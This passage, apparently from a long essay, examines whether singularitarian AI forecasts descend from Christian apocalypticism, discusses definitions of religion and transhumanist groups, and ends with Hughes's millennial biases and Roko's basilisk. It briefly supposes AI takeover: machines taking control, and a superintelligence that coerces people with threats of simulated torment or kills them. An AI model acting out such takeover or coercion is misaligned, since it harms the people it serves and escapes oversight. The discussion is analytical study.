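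Kurzweil's epochs also follow Teilhard's order, though Kurzweil does not say where he got the scheme. The early steps are weak evidence of influence, since matter, life and brains did appear in that sequence. The last step, in which the whole universe becomes intelligent, is better evidence, because neither writer could have taken it from the history of the universe so far. Books, a friendship and an acknowledged borrowing also support the link to Teilhard, which is more evidence than most claims of descent have. But Teilhard was an unusual Christian, and his superiors would not let him publish his main work in his lifetime.

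### Is progress a Christian idea?

German philosophers had argued about a broader version of this question. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith held that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian hope. He argued that the Greeks generally thought events recur and saw no goal in history as a whole, whereas Jews and Christians believed history moves in one direction toward a final fulfilment. In his account, Condorcet, Marx and other philosophers of progress dropped God but kept this belief. Recent doctoral work on transhumanism often makes a similar argument. *Singularitarianism and the New Millennium* (Antosca 2018) traces singularitarianism back to Latin Christendom, and *Transhumanism* (Sherbert 2024) calls the wider movement a "survival" of Christian ideology in secular-scientific guise.

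Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularisation" had once meant the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought scholars who used the word should have to prove their case as they would a property claim. They had to identify what was taken, show that it had belonged to Christianity, and show that it was still the same thing afterwards. He thought the idea of progress failed this test. Christians awaited an event that would break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect a process they can already observe to continue. He traced their idea to early modern experience, such as that of astronomers whose results depended on centuries of accumulated observations.

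Blumenberg also attributed the close resemblance between progress and providence to a process he called "reoccupation". He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. When the Christian answer lost authority, the question remained, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer it with the ideas they had. They expanded the modest idea that knowledge accumulates into an account of all history, which took the place of God's plan.

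Löwith's account fits the shape of Kurzweil's forecast, a single history running from the first atoms to a destination. Blumenberg's account also fits how Kurzweil argues for it. Moore's law is an observation about chip manufacturing and owes nothing to theology. Kurzweil treats it as one case of a general law and ends with the destiny of the universe, a question that did not come from chip making. Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation explains both the secular material and the grand conclusion, while Löwith's account explains only the conclusion.

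Vinge is harder to place because his Singularity divides history in two, as the end of the world does, but its causes are already at work within history, and he does not say what purpose any of it serves. Good's argument is even less relevant to the dispute because it does not depend on any view of history. A reader could accept the intelligence explosion and still think, as Löwith's Greeks did, that civilisations rise and fall without a goal.

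Both philosophers also separated faith from progress more sharply than many believers in progress did. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist and Unitarian minister, wrote in 1768 that the end of the world would be "glorious and paradisaical". He regarded the growth of knowledge as part of God's plan, so his belief in progress was religious rather than secularised. Kurzweil has an institutional link to Priestley, having attended a Unitarian church as a child, but the teaching he describes in *The Singularity Is Near* is very different from Priestley's millennialism. He recalls that the children studied one religion after another and learned that there are many paths to the truth.

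### The comparison with Japan

If Christian culture produced Apocalyptic AI, a country without much Christianity should have produced something else, and Geraci finds that Japan did. Japanese people welcome robots into public life, which he connects with Shinto, in which sacred power (*kami*) can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests often performed rituals when robots arrived at a factory. The roboticist Minoru Asada says that Japanese people think everything has a soul, so they see a machine as "a friend or partner". Another roboticist, Masahiro Mori, wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Geraci concludes that religious beliefs directly affect how a culture makes and receives technology.

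Comparing two countries can't settle the matter, because they differ in too many ways besides religion. Japan's post-war industry, its shortage of workers and its comics about friendly robots could each have made people fond of robots. Geraci also compares different kinds of evidence, since his Western material is forecasts about minds and his Japanese material is mostly attitudes to factory machines. He himself notes that Mori's remark means less than it seems to, because the buddha-nature is in everything. Mori has also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Buddhism has millennial prophecies too, including the one about 80,000-year lives. Japanese writers could have used these to forecast a machine paradise but apparently didn't, so the availability of a religious idea is evidently not enough to produce such a forecast.

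A better test would include several countries where religion and industry vary independently. South Korea has an advanced robotics industry and a large Christian minority, so researchers could ask whether Korean Christians, Buddhists and unbelievers expect different things from AI. Even this would detect only what people absorb from their upbringing, and someone in Seoul or Tokyo could get the outlook from Kurzweil's books rather than from a church.

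### Race and eugenics

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, thinks Geraci left out the division between themselves and outsiders that Christians passed on along with their apocalyptic ideas. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (Ali 2019), he argues that medieval Christians formed their identity against a Muslim enemy. Joachim of Fiore cast Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus, who held Joachim's views, hoped to liberate Jerusalem. The conquest of the Americas then created a world order that ranked people by race. Ali argues that Europeans have redrawn the dividing line several times, from Christian and heathen to white and nonwhite, and that transhumanists are now redrawing it between the transhuman and the merely human. He calls this "algorithmic racism" because each version repeats the same operation. He sees talk of AI as an existential risk,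 a threat to humanity's survival, as a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for maintaining white dominance while others contest it.

Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism and called it a powerful remonstrance. Ali claims that racial anxiety contributed to transhumanism, not that it caused it. Scholars can document the medieval part of his account from the writings of Joachim and Columbus, but he offers no comparable evidence connecting Columbus with people who write about AI. For the modern part, he relies mainly on the movement's overwhelmingly white, male and Western membership and on examples such as a 2017 *Wired* feature on "Earth's Guardians", whose photograph showed six white Europeans. Many academic fields have had a similar membership, so the photograph can't establish what purpose worry about AI serves. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali 2024) later restated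 the argument in terms of political theology.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a much shorter line of descent. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, and trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here, a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to try to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly). As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the paper, earlier eugenicists tried to stop people they considered unfit from having children.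 A second wave, which the TESCREAL bundle exemplifies, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation.

Julian Huxley is the clearest link between transhumanism and both Christianity and eugenics. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) describes him as an outspoken eugenicist, and he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He was also a friend of the Jesuit Teilhard and introduced him to English readers. A historian tracing transhumanism through Huxley could therefore emphasize either source, but neither connection shows that transhumanism is essentially Christian or eugenicist.

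Hughes had answered an earlier form of Gebru and Torres's charge, writing that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction from genetic therapies that everyone could use. His reply addresses coercion but not the habit of ranking people by intelligence, which a person can keep while supporting reproductive freedom.

The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), replies that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics developed alongside it. So much of modern life shares this ancestry that it cannot simply discredit an idea. She instead sees a connection in how eugenicists and AI executives announce a handover to a new age. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious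 tenet of the future", and in a recent essay Sam Altman of OpenAI thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. People who announce a new age in this way also recast the past as preparation for it, which is a reason to be wary of any history they write of their own ideas.

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that people in the TESCREAL bundle share certain premises but objects that Torres treats them as having a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Huxley's eugenics would not explain that person's reasons, even if it explains someone else's.

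### The route through computing

A separate route to the Singularity starts with the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 he described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that a person can write down as exact rules. If thinking is such a procedure, a machine can think. In a 1951 lecture Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Good had worked under him at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and published the intelligence explosion argument in 1965. Vinge cited Good, and Yudkowsky placed himself in Good's school. Colleagues, citations and technical vocabulary link almost every step, so this line is the best documented by the ordinary standards of intellectual history. Geraci and Robinson themselves list Good among the early sources, with the engineer Vannevar Bush and the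 mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, before they credit Moravec and Kurzweil with the main themes of Apocalyptic AI.

Turing had to answer the objection that God gives souls only to human beings, so in his case Christianity was an obstacle to the idea that machines could think. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which sounds like a promise of salvation, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that claim.

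The computing route explains most of the AI risk argument: why people believe that machines can surpass them, that runaway growth in intelligence could follow, and that the makers might lose control. It also explains why uploading seems possible, since a program that runs on one machine can run on another. It doesn't explain why anyone would want to be uploaded. The wish to escape death can explain that, but it is too widespread to need a Christian origin. The resurrection of all the dead and the awakening of the universe are more specific hopes, and there is better evidence that these came by the religious route, mostly through Teilhard and Tipler. Without Teilhard's writing, Good could still have published the same paper and Kurzweil would still have had his curves, but Kurzweil might not have concluded that they end in an intelligent universe.

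## Is singularitarianism a religion?

Even scholars who agree on most of the facts about singularitarians disagree about whether singularitarianism is a religion, because they define religion differently. A substantive definition identifies religion by its content. The Victorian anthropologist E. B. Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings. A functional definition identifies religion by what beliefs and practices do for people, such as giving their lives meaning. The sociologist Émile Durkheim came closer to a functional definition in 1912, when he defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in one moral community.

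Most of these scholars write about transhumanism as a whole, of which singularitarianism is only a part. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) separates transhumanists who want to enhance people now from those who hope for immortality in computers. She calls the first outlook straightforwardly secular and finds the second "saturated with religious themes". Kurzweil is her main example of the second, so he and his admirers are the singularitarians most likely to count as religious.

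Singularitarianism probably isn't a religion on a substantive definition, which depends on what people believe. Horváth and Lovász (2026) report in *Transhumanist Religious Experience* that Boris Rähme calls transhumanism an ideology because most transhumanists never appeal to anything supernatural. Rähme doesn't require belief in a god. He would accept as religious a desire for transcendence combined with belief in "impersonal processes possessed of moral purpose". Kurzweil comes close to believing in such a process when he writes about the destiny of the universe, but Good and Vinge do not.

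Horváth and Lovász think that some of Bostrom's writing might also pass Rähme's test. In his "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman tells present-day people that its feelings are as far beyond theirs as its thoughts are. Horváth and Lovász call such a being "superior, even supernatural" compared with ordinary humans. But Bostrom's posthuman became superior by improving its brain, which does not make it supernatural any more than being smarter than mice makes humans supernatural.

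### Definitions that include it

Geraci reaches the opposite conclusion using a definition from the historian of religions David Chidester. For Chidester, people practise religion when they negotiate what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists plainly do this, so Geraci classes their groups as religious, although the groups generally call themselves philosophical and scientific. The definition also covers a biologist who writes about how people differ from apes and a novelist who writes about robots. Chidester accepts much of this breadth. In *Authentic Fakes* (2005), he also finds religious work in baseball, Coca-Cola and rock and roll.

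An "authentic fake", in Chidester's sense, is a fraudulent set of practices that still does real religious work, such as giving people a sense of transcendence or forming a community. Geraci considers the strand of transhumanism that draws on Moravec and Kurzweil a clear example. "Fraudulent" is an odd word for this, because Kurzweil appears to believe his forecasts, and being wrong about 2045 would not make him a fraud. Fieldwork could test whether transhumanist groups give their members a sense of transcendence and community, but Geraci simply states that they do and never describes a meeting.

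Amarnath Amarasingam, a scholar of religion, argued in 2008 that futurology is a new religious movement, the term scholars use for many groups that others call cults. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes his list of the characteristics of such movements and says that transhumanists have them, especially those who look forward to immortality in computers. Singularitarians match some of these characteristics better than others.

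| Mark of a new religious movement | Singularitarians |
|---|---|
| It meets the needs of individual members | Many hope to live longer, but Yudkowsky's principles excluded anyone who wanted to escape alone |
| It claims esoteric knowledge | Kurzweil prints his graphs in popular books |
| It offers an ecstatic or transfiguring experience | Only in the future, once uploading works |
| It is loosely organised and has no systematic orientation to wider society | The organisation is loose, but Kurzweil has addressed Congress and his university courts executives |
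| It centres on a charismatic leader and may collapse without one | Kurzweil has admirers, but the idea did not start with him, and Yudkowsky's rejection of his own early writings did not end it |

Amarasingam's summary of futurology as having "charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique, and a fairly complete vision of salvation" fits Kurzweil's circle better. The early psychoanalysts would also fit this description, with Freud, his books, an air of hidden knowledge and the promise of a cure. Tirosh-Samuelson goes further and says that Kurzweil cultivates a personal cult like any other guru's, but she does not describe what its followers do.

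Her own term, "secularist faith", is more modest. It describes a hybrid in which transhumanists turn religious hopes into secular ones and also credit technology with the power to save. She grants that the answer depends on the definition of religion, and she lists features that scholars look for, including supernatural beings, a line between sacred and profane, prayer, a moral code, and a worldview with a way of life and a group to promote it. Transhumanists have the worldview and the group but mostly lack gods and prayer. She then finds similarities that are not on that list, such as a pursuit of perfection, a wish to end poverty and sickness, and a belief that the future will be better than the past, most of which would also be true of secular public health reformers.

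Tirosh-Samuelson nonetheless concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures" and predicts that it will eventually develop rituals. Rationalists had already begun something similar in December 2011, when Raymond Arnold, a member of their New York community, organised the first Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches about the human past and future. Rationalists in other cities have since held their own. These gatherings are better evidence of a religious function than parallels between texts, but they are evidence about rationalists, who can take part without expecting a Singularity.

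William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and transhumanist, offers a theory in *The Transhuman Heresy* (2005) that would explain why transhumanists and religious believers want such similar things. He argues that people seek rewards and use whatever methods they know to get them. Nobody has ever had a method for getting eternal life, so people looked for someone who could supply it in exchange for something else. Over many generations, rumour and fantasy produced supernatural exchange partners, and priests gained status as go-betweens. He calls religion a "pseudosolution" that comforts people for the lack of a reward they cannot get, whereas transhumanists hope to deliver the reward itself. Bainbridge thinks that if they succeed they may put the churches out of business, and he predicts that the churches will try to suppress them first.

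On Bainbridge's account, people turn to religion when they bargain with supernatural partners. Singularitarians instead rely on a plan, possibly a very bad one. If uploading proves to be a pseudosolution, that alone would not make singularitarianism a religion. The Chinese emperors who took mercury to live for ever were also following a bad plan. Bainbridge does not always keep religion separate from such plans himself, since he has also promoted transhumanism as a religion for a galactic civilisation.

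He tested the supposed rivalry on 435 people, recruited at a transhumanist conference in 2003 and then in classes at religious colleges and a secular university. They read seven short stories about people who planned to use radical technology, and judged whether each plan was good. On average, 26 percent of those who had no doubt that God exists approved of a plan, compared with 39 percent of the rest. When the plan was to move one's mind into a computer by a process that destroys the brain, the figures were 10 and 28 percent. Some believers thought such plans pointless as well as wrong, because Jesus already offered eternal life.

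Bainbridge calls this a pilot study. He sought out religious conservatives and transhumanists because he wanted people with strong views, so the gap might be smaller in a random sample. Even a large gap would not make transhumanism a religion, because churches can oppose something without regarding it as a rival faith, as they did when they campaigned against gambling and Sunday sport.

### Marxism, environmentalism and football

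Functional definitions of religion tend to include more than their users intend. A committed Marxist in 1930 had an account of all history, a cause to die for, martyrs, songs, and Lenin's embalmed body in Moscow. Tirosh-Samuelson herself writes that Julian Huxley's "religion without revelation" had much in common with communism, and notes that Haldane and Bernal both belonged to the Communist Party of Great Britain. Environmentalists can have a lost paradise, a coming catastrophe and rules about what to eat, and the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion in a 2003 speech. Football supporters gather every week, sing together, wear the colours, travel long distances to matches and bring up their children to support the same team. The average reader of Kurzweil may have done nothing more than buy a book, so the average season-ticket holder is more religious by Durkheim's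 test of a moral community.

British employment law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, so judges can rule on a belief without deciding whether it is a religion. In 2009 a judge ruled that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a duty to act on it, could qualify for protection. In 2022 a tribunal in Glasgow rejected a similar claim from a supporter of Rangers football club. The term "philosophical belief" would also suit most singularitarians, because it describes a serious conviction that shapes how a person lives without implying gods or worship.

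If a religion is anything that gives people purpose and company, then singularitarianism is one for some of its followers, but so are Marxism, environmentalism and football. The label then doesn't set singularitarians apart from many other people with a cause. Definitions strict enough to exclude football usually require something supernatural, which also excludes most singularitarians. A critic can't fairly use the loose definition to call singularitarianism a religion and then let readers assume that it involves dogma and blind faith.

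Horváth and Lovász want to call transhumanism a religion, but they see the danger of applying such labels too broadly. They object that the political philosopher Eric Voegelin erased the differences between utopian movements of the left and right by describing them as forms of "gnosticism". A writer in The New Atlantis makes a similar complaint more bluntly, granting that transhumanism is a religion if religion means a strongly held guide to life that depends on faith, but comparing this to offering Coke as a substitute for red wine because both are dark and drinkable. The writer argues instead that transhumanism is about pride, while biblical religions teach humility. That would separate transhumanists from many Christians and Jews, but Homer's portrayal of the Greek gods shows that humility is a poor test of religion in general.

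Ahmedi (2024) goes furthest, saying that transhumanism can be called a philosophy of life, a lifestyle, an ideology, a new age belief, a new religious movement and "a religion in the sociological sense", all at once. Calling transhumanism a religion does little to classify it if five other labels apply equally well.

Calling singularitarianism a religion may still be useful as a prompt for research. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen argue that the line between secular and sacred varies across time and place, so they see little reason to treat it as fixed for AI. They cite van Geuns, who uses "AI secular religion" as a term for where to look when people "assign miracles to a coming age". A researcher can follow that advice and observe a technology conference without first deciding that anyone there belongs to a religion.

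### How members describe themselves

Transhumanists usually reject the label of religion. Bostrom has called transhumanism an extension of secular humanism, and the World Transhumanist Association described it as a philosophical and cultural movement that offers no answers about the ultimate purpose of existence. Max More, in a passage that the Lausanne Movement quotes, concedes that transhumanism can fulfil some of the functions of a religion, but without a higher power, anything supernatural, or faith. More and Tirosh-Samuelson therefore mostly agree on the facts.

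The association's surveys support the denial as far as belief in gods goes. Hughes reports that in 2007 more than 90 percent of respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace or redemption. Ninety percent said that the meaning of life came from human responsibility and opportunity rather than revelation. About two-thirds were atheists, agnostics, secular humanists or other nontheists, but a third reported some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8 percent who were Christian, 5 percent who were "spiritual" and 4 percent who were Buddhist. If everyone answered the questions about progress and religion, at least two-thirds of the religious respondents must also have expected progress to come from human accomplishment.

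The survey respondents were members of a transhumanist association who chose to reply, and most were probably not singularitarians. The association had about 5,000 members, but Hughes does not say how many answered. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports that 90 percent of the respondents were men. The association's two earlier surveys, in 2004 and 2005, drew more than 1,100 respondents, 45 percent of whom lived in the United States (Hughes, 2007, *H+ and Religion*).

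The 2016 LessWrong survey covered a different but overlapping group, readers of Yudkowsky's rationality forum and related sites who chose to answer a long online questionnaire. Of these, 84.2 percent were not religious. LessWrong readers had probably heard the AI risk argument more often than most people, but many did not accept it, and the survey was not a sample of singularitarians either.

Scholars answer that people's descriptions of themselves do not settle whether a movement is religious. Geraci cites Ian Reader, who studies religion in Japan and whose Japanese acquaintances regularly tell him that Japanese religion no longer exists. Reader finds that people there still absorb religious ideas and activities without thinking of them as religious. Many American evangelicals similarly say that Christianity is a relationship and not a religion, but sociologists still count them as Christians.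 Members' statements are good evidence of whether they believe in God but much weaker evidence of what their meetings do for them, which is why fieldwork such as Beth Singler's is valuable.

Some critics treat transhumanists' denial that their movement is a religion as evidence that it is one. The journalist Brian Alexander wrote of transhumanists and other biotechnology enthusiasts that "the true believers deny their faith is a religion but it is". First Things' *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists* cites a 2012 poll in which about 71 percent of the readers of a transhumanist website were atheists or agnostics, and takes this as support for the view that transhumanism is a religion, a desperate attempt to get the benefits of faith without God. But the same critic could also have cited a finding that 71 percent were devout. A better test would compare how attached atheists and churchgoers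 in the movement are to transhumanism. If it fills a gap left by lost faith, the atheists should be more attached, but Hughes's figures do not include that comparison.

The philosopher Patrick Hopkins argues in *Transcending the Animal* (2005) that transhumanism resembles religion in one respect but is not best understood as one. He compares responses to the idea that people are merely clever, mortal animals with no grand purpose. Some secular humanists are content with that, and others are disappointed but learn to cope. Religious believers and transhumanists both find it intolerable and work to become something more, believers through prayer and moral discipline and transhumanists through technology. In this respect, transhumanists have more in common with believers than with secular humanists, even though they share the secular humanists' picture of the world. Hopkins adds that religious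 people can adopt transhumanism for religious ends.

### Mormon transhumanists and an AI church

Some transhumanists combine transhumanism with religious belief. The Mormon Transhumanist Association had 120 members at the end of 2010, of whom 77 percent belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77 percent called themselves theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association 2011). Mormon doctrine makes the combination easier than it would be for most Christians. Joseph Smith taught in 1844 that humans can become gods, and Tirosh-Samuelson notes that Mormons believe in progress after death and in a God who also progresses.

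In a 2006 document that Hughes quotes, the association compared the Millennium with the Singularity point by point. It described both as near, though critics scoff, and said both would change minds and bodies and extend life indefinitely. It also said people would do some of the work themselves, because transfiguration and resurrection "may be ordinances for us to perform for each other" (an ordinance is a Mormon rite, such as baptism). The members were pleased with this comparison, which is much the same as the one Geraci makes from outside. When Hughes warned that millennial thinking makes people passive, the association's founder, Cannon (2008), replied as a Mormon in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, telling readers to treat dire prophecies as warnings of outcomes they should work to avert.

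The anthropologist Jon Bialecki wrote an ethnography of the group, *Machines for Making Gods* (2022). Horváth and Lovász quote passages in which Cannon says that dead parents and children are "only absent for a moment" and a member remembers a difficult childbirth. She lay listening to the machines that had saved her and her son, and grew fond of them. Horváth and Lovász build their argument on stories like hers. They follow the psychologist William James, who located religion in individual experience, and they find in her account all four of his marks of a mystical state: it is hard to put into words, seems to reveal a truth, does not last, and comes over a person from outside.

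She was certainly passive, but she seems to have had little trouble describing her experience. She belonged to a group of religious transhumanists, so her story cannot show whether transhumanism would produce such feelings in someone with no religion. Horváth and Lovász acknowledge that researchers still need to collect the experiences of other transhumanists.

Mormon transhumanists share most of their technical hopes with secular transhumanists. On a substantive definition, they are religious because of their belief in God, their scripture and the rites of their church, all of which they would have without the Singularity. Their example is weak evidence against the idea that transhumanism takes the place of a religion, since they evidently did not need to give theirs up to adopt it. The evidence is weak because people can take part in two religions at once, as many Japanese people do when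 they visit both Shinto shrines and Buddhist temples and see no conflict.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded Way of the Future as an independent church in 2015. Its purpose was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to worship that Godhead. He told *Wired* in 2017 that he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes, but that he had no other word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. He planned a gospel called *The Manual*, ceremonies and perhaps a building. There is little evidence that regular worship ever began. He closed the church in 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund, then said in 2023 that he was reviving it. Way of the Future called itself a church and had an object of worship, though not a supernatural one, but it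 had very little of the shared life that counts as religion under functional definitions. The rationalists who sing at the Secular Solstice have much more of it, though most of them would say they have no religion.

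## Does the prediction of AI catastrophe fit the millenarian pattern?

Geraci, Cole-Turner and Tirosh-Samuelson took most of their examples from people who expect machines to save them, but many people who now write about superintelligence expect it to kill them. Yudkowsky himself went from hoping for superintelligence to fearing it. Scholars have mostly applied the old categories to this new belief, though those categories come from the study of people who looked forward to the end of the world.

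### Hughes's four biases

Hughes tried to cover both hope and fear in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*. The chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. He begins with the Christian division between premillennialists and postmillennialists, then adds amillennialists, who think the good age has already begun in some institution, although bad things still happen. Augustine thought that institution was the Church, and Hughes's secular examples are Communists abroad who took Stalin's or Mao's regime for a paradise. He finds the other two types among Marxists. Some thought capitalism would collapse on its own and revolutionaries only had to explain the process to the workers, while Leninists thought a vanguard had to act.

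Hughes then describes four biases: utopianism, apocalypticism, fatalism and messianism. Utopians are too optimistic about how things will turn out, and apocalyptics are too pessimistic. Fatalism is typical of premillennialists, who think people can't affect the timetable. Messianism is typical of movements that gather around one leader or group. Hughes concedes that each of the four is sometimes a reasonable response.

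| Bias | The mistake | A case where Hughes thinks the response made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Taking a wonderful outcome for granted | The end of the Cold War, 1989–91 |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Taking a disastrous outcome for granted | The Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Fatalism | Thinking that nothing people do will matter | A gamma-ray burst from colliding neutron stars |
| Messianism | Thinking that one person, group or project must save everyone | The careers of Gandhi and Einstein |

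According to Hughes, people with any of these biases underrate politics. Someone who is sure of the outcome, or sure that a chosen few will decide it, has little reason to campaign for a law.

Hughes's main example of technological pessimism is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up certain work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because its products, such as engineered germs, could copy themselves. Hughes points out that Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and when, and differed only about the likely result. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus because they feared terrorists would use it. Their agreement is a good reason to study hope and fear together. It does not make either of them religious, since people can agree about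 what is coming and disagree about the result without any religious belief.

Hughes does not think alarm is always harmful. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would fail when 1999 became 2000. Some Christians saw this as a sign of the End Times, and some people with no religious motive bought generators, guns and food. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January 2000 passed without major disruption. Many analysts credit the repairs, though others dispute how much of the work was necessary. When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecast may have been wrong or people may have acted on it in time, and the apocalyptic talk around it does not help us tell which.

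### Was Yudkowsky's institute messianic?

In his 2012 article, Hughes wrote that his earlier chapter had treated Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as the "messianic" version of singularitarianism. The chapter names neither, although Yudkowsky wrote the next chapter in the same book, on errors in judging risk. Hughes's reason in 2012 was that singularitarians consider governments too slow and stupid to avert a catastrophe, which leaves the choice between catastrophe and millennium to a few computer scientists who might build the first superintelligence with "friendliness code" at its core. He called this a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a literal *deus ex machina*, and a form of magical thinking.

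The institute's early history supports much of this description. A profile of Yudkowsky in the New Statesman (2025) reports that the institute's founding goal was to create a transhuman AI. A small group meant to save the world by making something with godlike powers, and it put little effort into legislation. The word "magical" is less fair, because programmers who overestimate what they can write are making an engineering mistake, as did people who tried to build perpetual-motion machines.

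The institute's staff also based their sense of a special mission on a premise, that the first superintelligence could improve itself faster than any rival could catch up. If that is true, whoever built it would have a unique part in history, and Hughes allows that some individuals do have such a part. To say that the staff were deluded about their role, he needs to show that the premise is false, but he says that his chapter is not about the evidence for such forecasts.

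The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also changed. Lawfare describes how Yudkowsky and others began as optimists about constraining future AIs and grew steadily more pessimistic. In 2024 the institute put policy and public persuasion ahead of its technical research. The next year Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they ask governments to stop everyone, themselves included, from building superintelligence. Hughes had recommended something similar in 2008 as the cure for messianism. He called for political engagement and for regulating whole fields of technology instead of focusing on particular people or firms. His label of messianism therefore suits the institute of the 2000s much better than the present one. Apocalyptic pessimism is the obvious replacement, but Hughes considers that a bias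 only if the evidence doesn't justify it.

### Singler's conference and forum

In a 2019 study, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who worked at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, presents a transhumanist conference as an example of "existential hope" and the LessWrong forum as an example of "existential despair". She calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, which means recording what people fear, what forms the fears take and where in the surrounding culture they come from.

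A philosophical society founded by undergraduates held the conference at a British university in 2016. About 60 people, mostly young white men studying philosophy or the sciences, came over two days. Singler listened to the panels, took part in discussions and joined a group for newcomers. A speaker she calls E said there was "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings", and suggested altering people to be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and docile society. E replied that happier people would be more active, and the conversation moved on to posthumans who leave the earth for the stars.

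Singler sees Geraci's pattern in this: new bodies, a new world and unhappiness with the present one. She also told the newcomers' group that the society's search for one rule to ground all ethics sounded rather like theology, and the members strongly denied it. This exchange is useful evidence because nobody had written it for publication. But Singler observed for only two days and did not see whether the search for the rule shaped the members' daily lives.

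Singler mostly read LessWrong without posting, a method that captures what people write but not what they feel, and that misses the many members who never write anything. She also chose her two cases to illustrate hope and despair, so they can't show how common either is. The cases differ in subject as well as mood. The conference speakers wanted to end suffering with several technologies, only one of which was AI, while her main example from the forum concerns a single frightening idea about AI.

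### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that readers later named Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. It supposes that people will one day build a superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. Because people die each day it is delayed, the superintelligence would want people in the past to have hurried. It cannot change the past, but people might start helping now if they predict that it will punish those who knew about it and did not help. Roko argued that it would therefore carry out the punishment, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of the offenders. By this reasoning, anyone who reads the argument is at risk, because they now know about the machine.

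Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. He added that he hoped the argument was false. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the ban lasted five years, and later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential.

A step near the end of the reasoning is weak because, once the machine exists, its makers have already done whatever they were going to do, so torturing people would gain it nothing. Roko needed a further theory in which a rational agent carries out threats that are now useless because it is the kind of agent whose threats people believed. Even under that theory, the machine would have no reason to threaten people who refuse to give in.

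Singler discusses the idea at greater length in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a 2017 article on how such thought experiments draw on older religious arguments. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent, because a believer who is wrong loses little, while an unbeliever who is wrong may lose everything. Singler told Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, that the basilisk is an example of "implicit religion", a term for religious patterns in settings that people think of as secular. Some forum members noticed the likeness to religion themselves and said they had already heard the same ideas in Sunday school.

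Roko's basilisk very closely resembles religious ideas of divine judgment. It has a judge who knows what everyone did, a duty that binds only those who have heard the message, and torment after death. It also has the same flaw as Pascal's wager. Diderot objected that an imam could argue as Pascal did, and a reader of Roko could equally imagine a machine that punishes people for having helped to build it.

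One banned thread is much weaker evidence about the forum. The basilisk owes much of its fame to the ban, which made people curious. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, about four in five of those who answered said the basilisk had never made them anxious, and most thought the argument was wrong, though people it had badly frightened may have left by then. The ban also counts against critics' accusation that the forum used the basilisk to raise money for AI research, since a fundraiser would hardly have forbidden people to discuss it. Singler mentions the comparison of this alleged fundraising with the sale of indulgences.

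The basilisk also differs from the usual forecast of AI catastrophe, and a person can fear one while dismissing the other. Roko's machine tries to promote human welfare and punishes people for moral reasons. The machine in the usual forecast has goals that nobody intended, and it kills believers and unbelievers alike because they are in the way.

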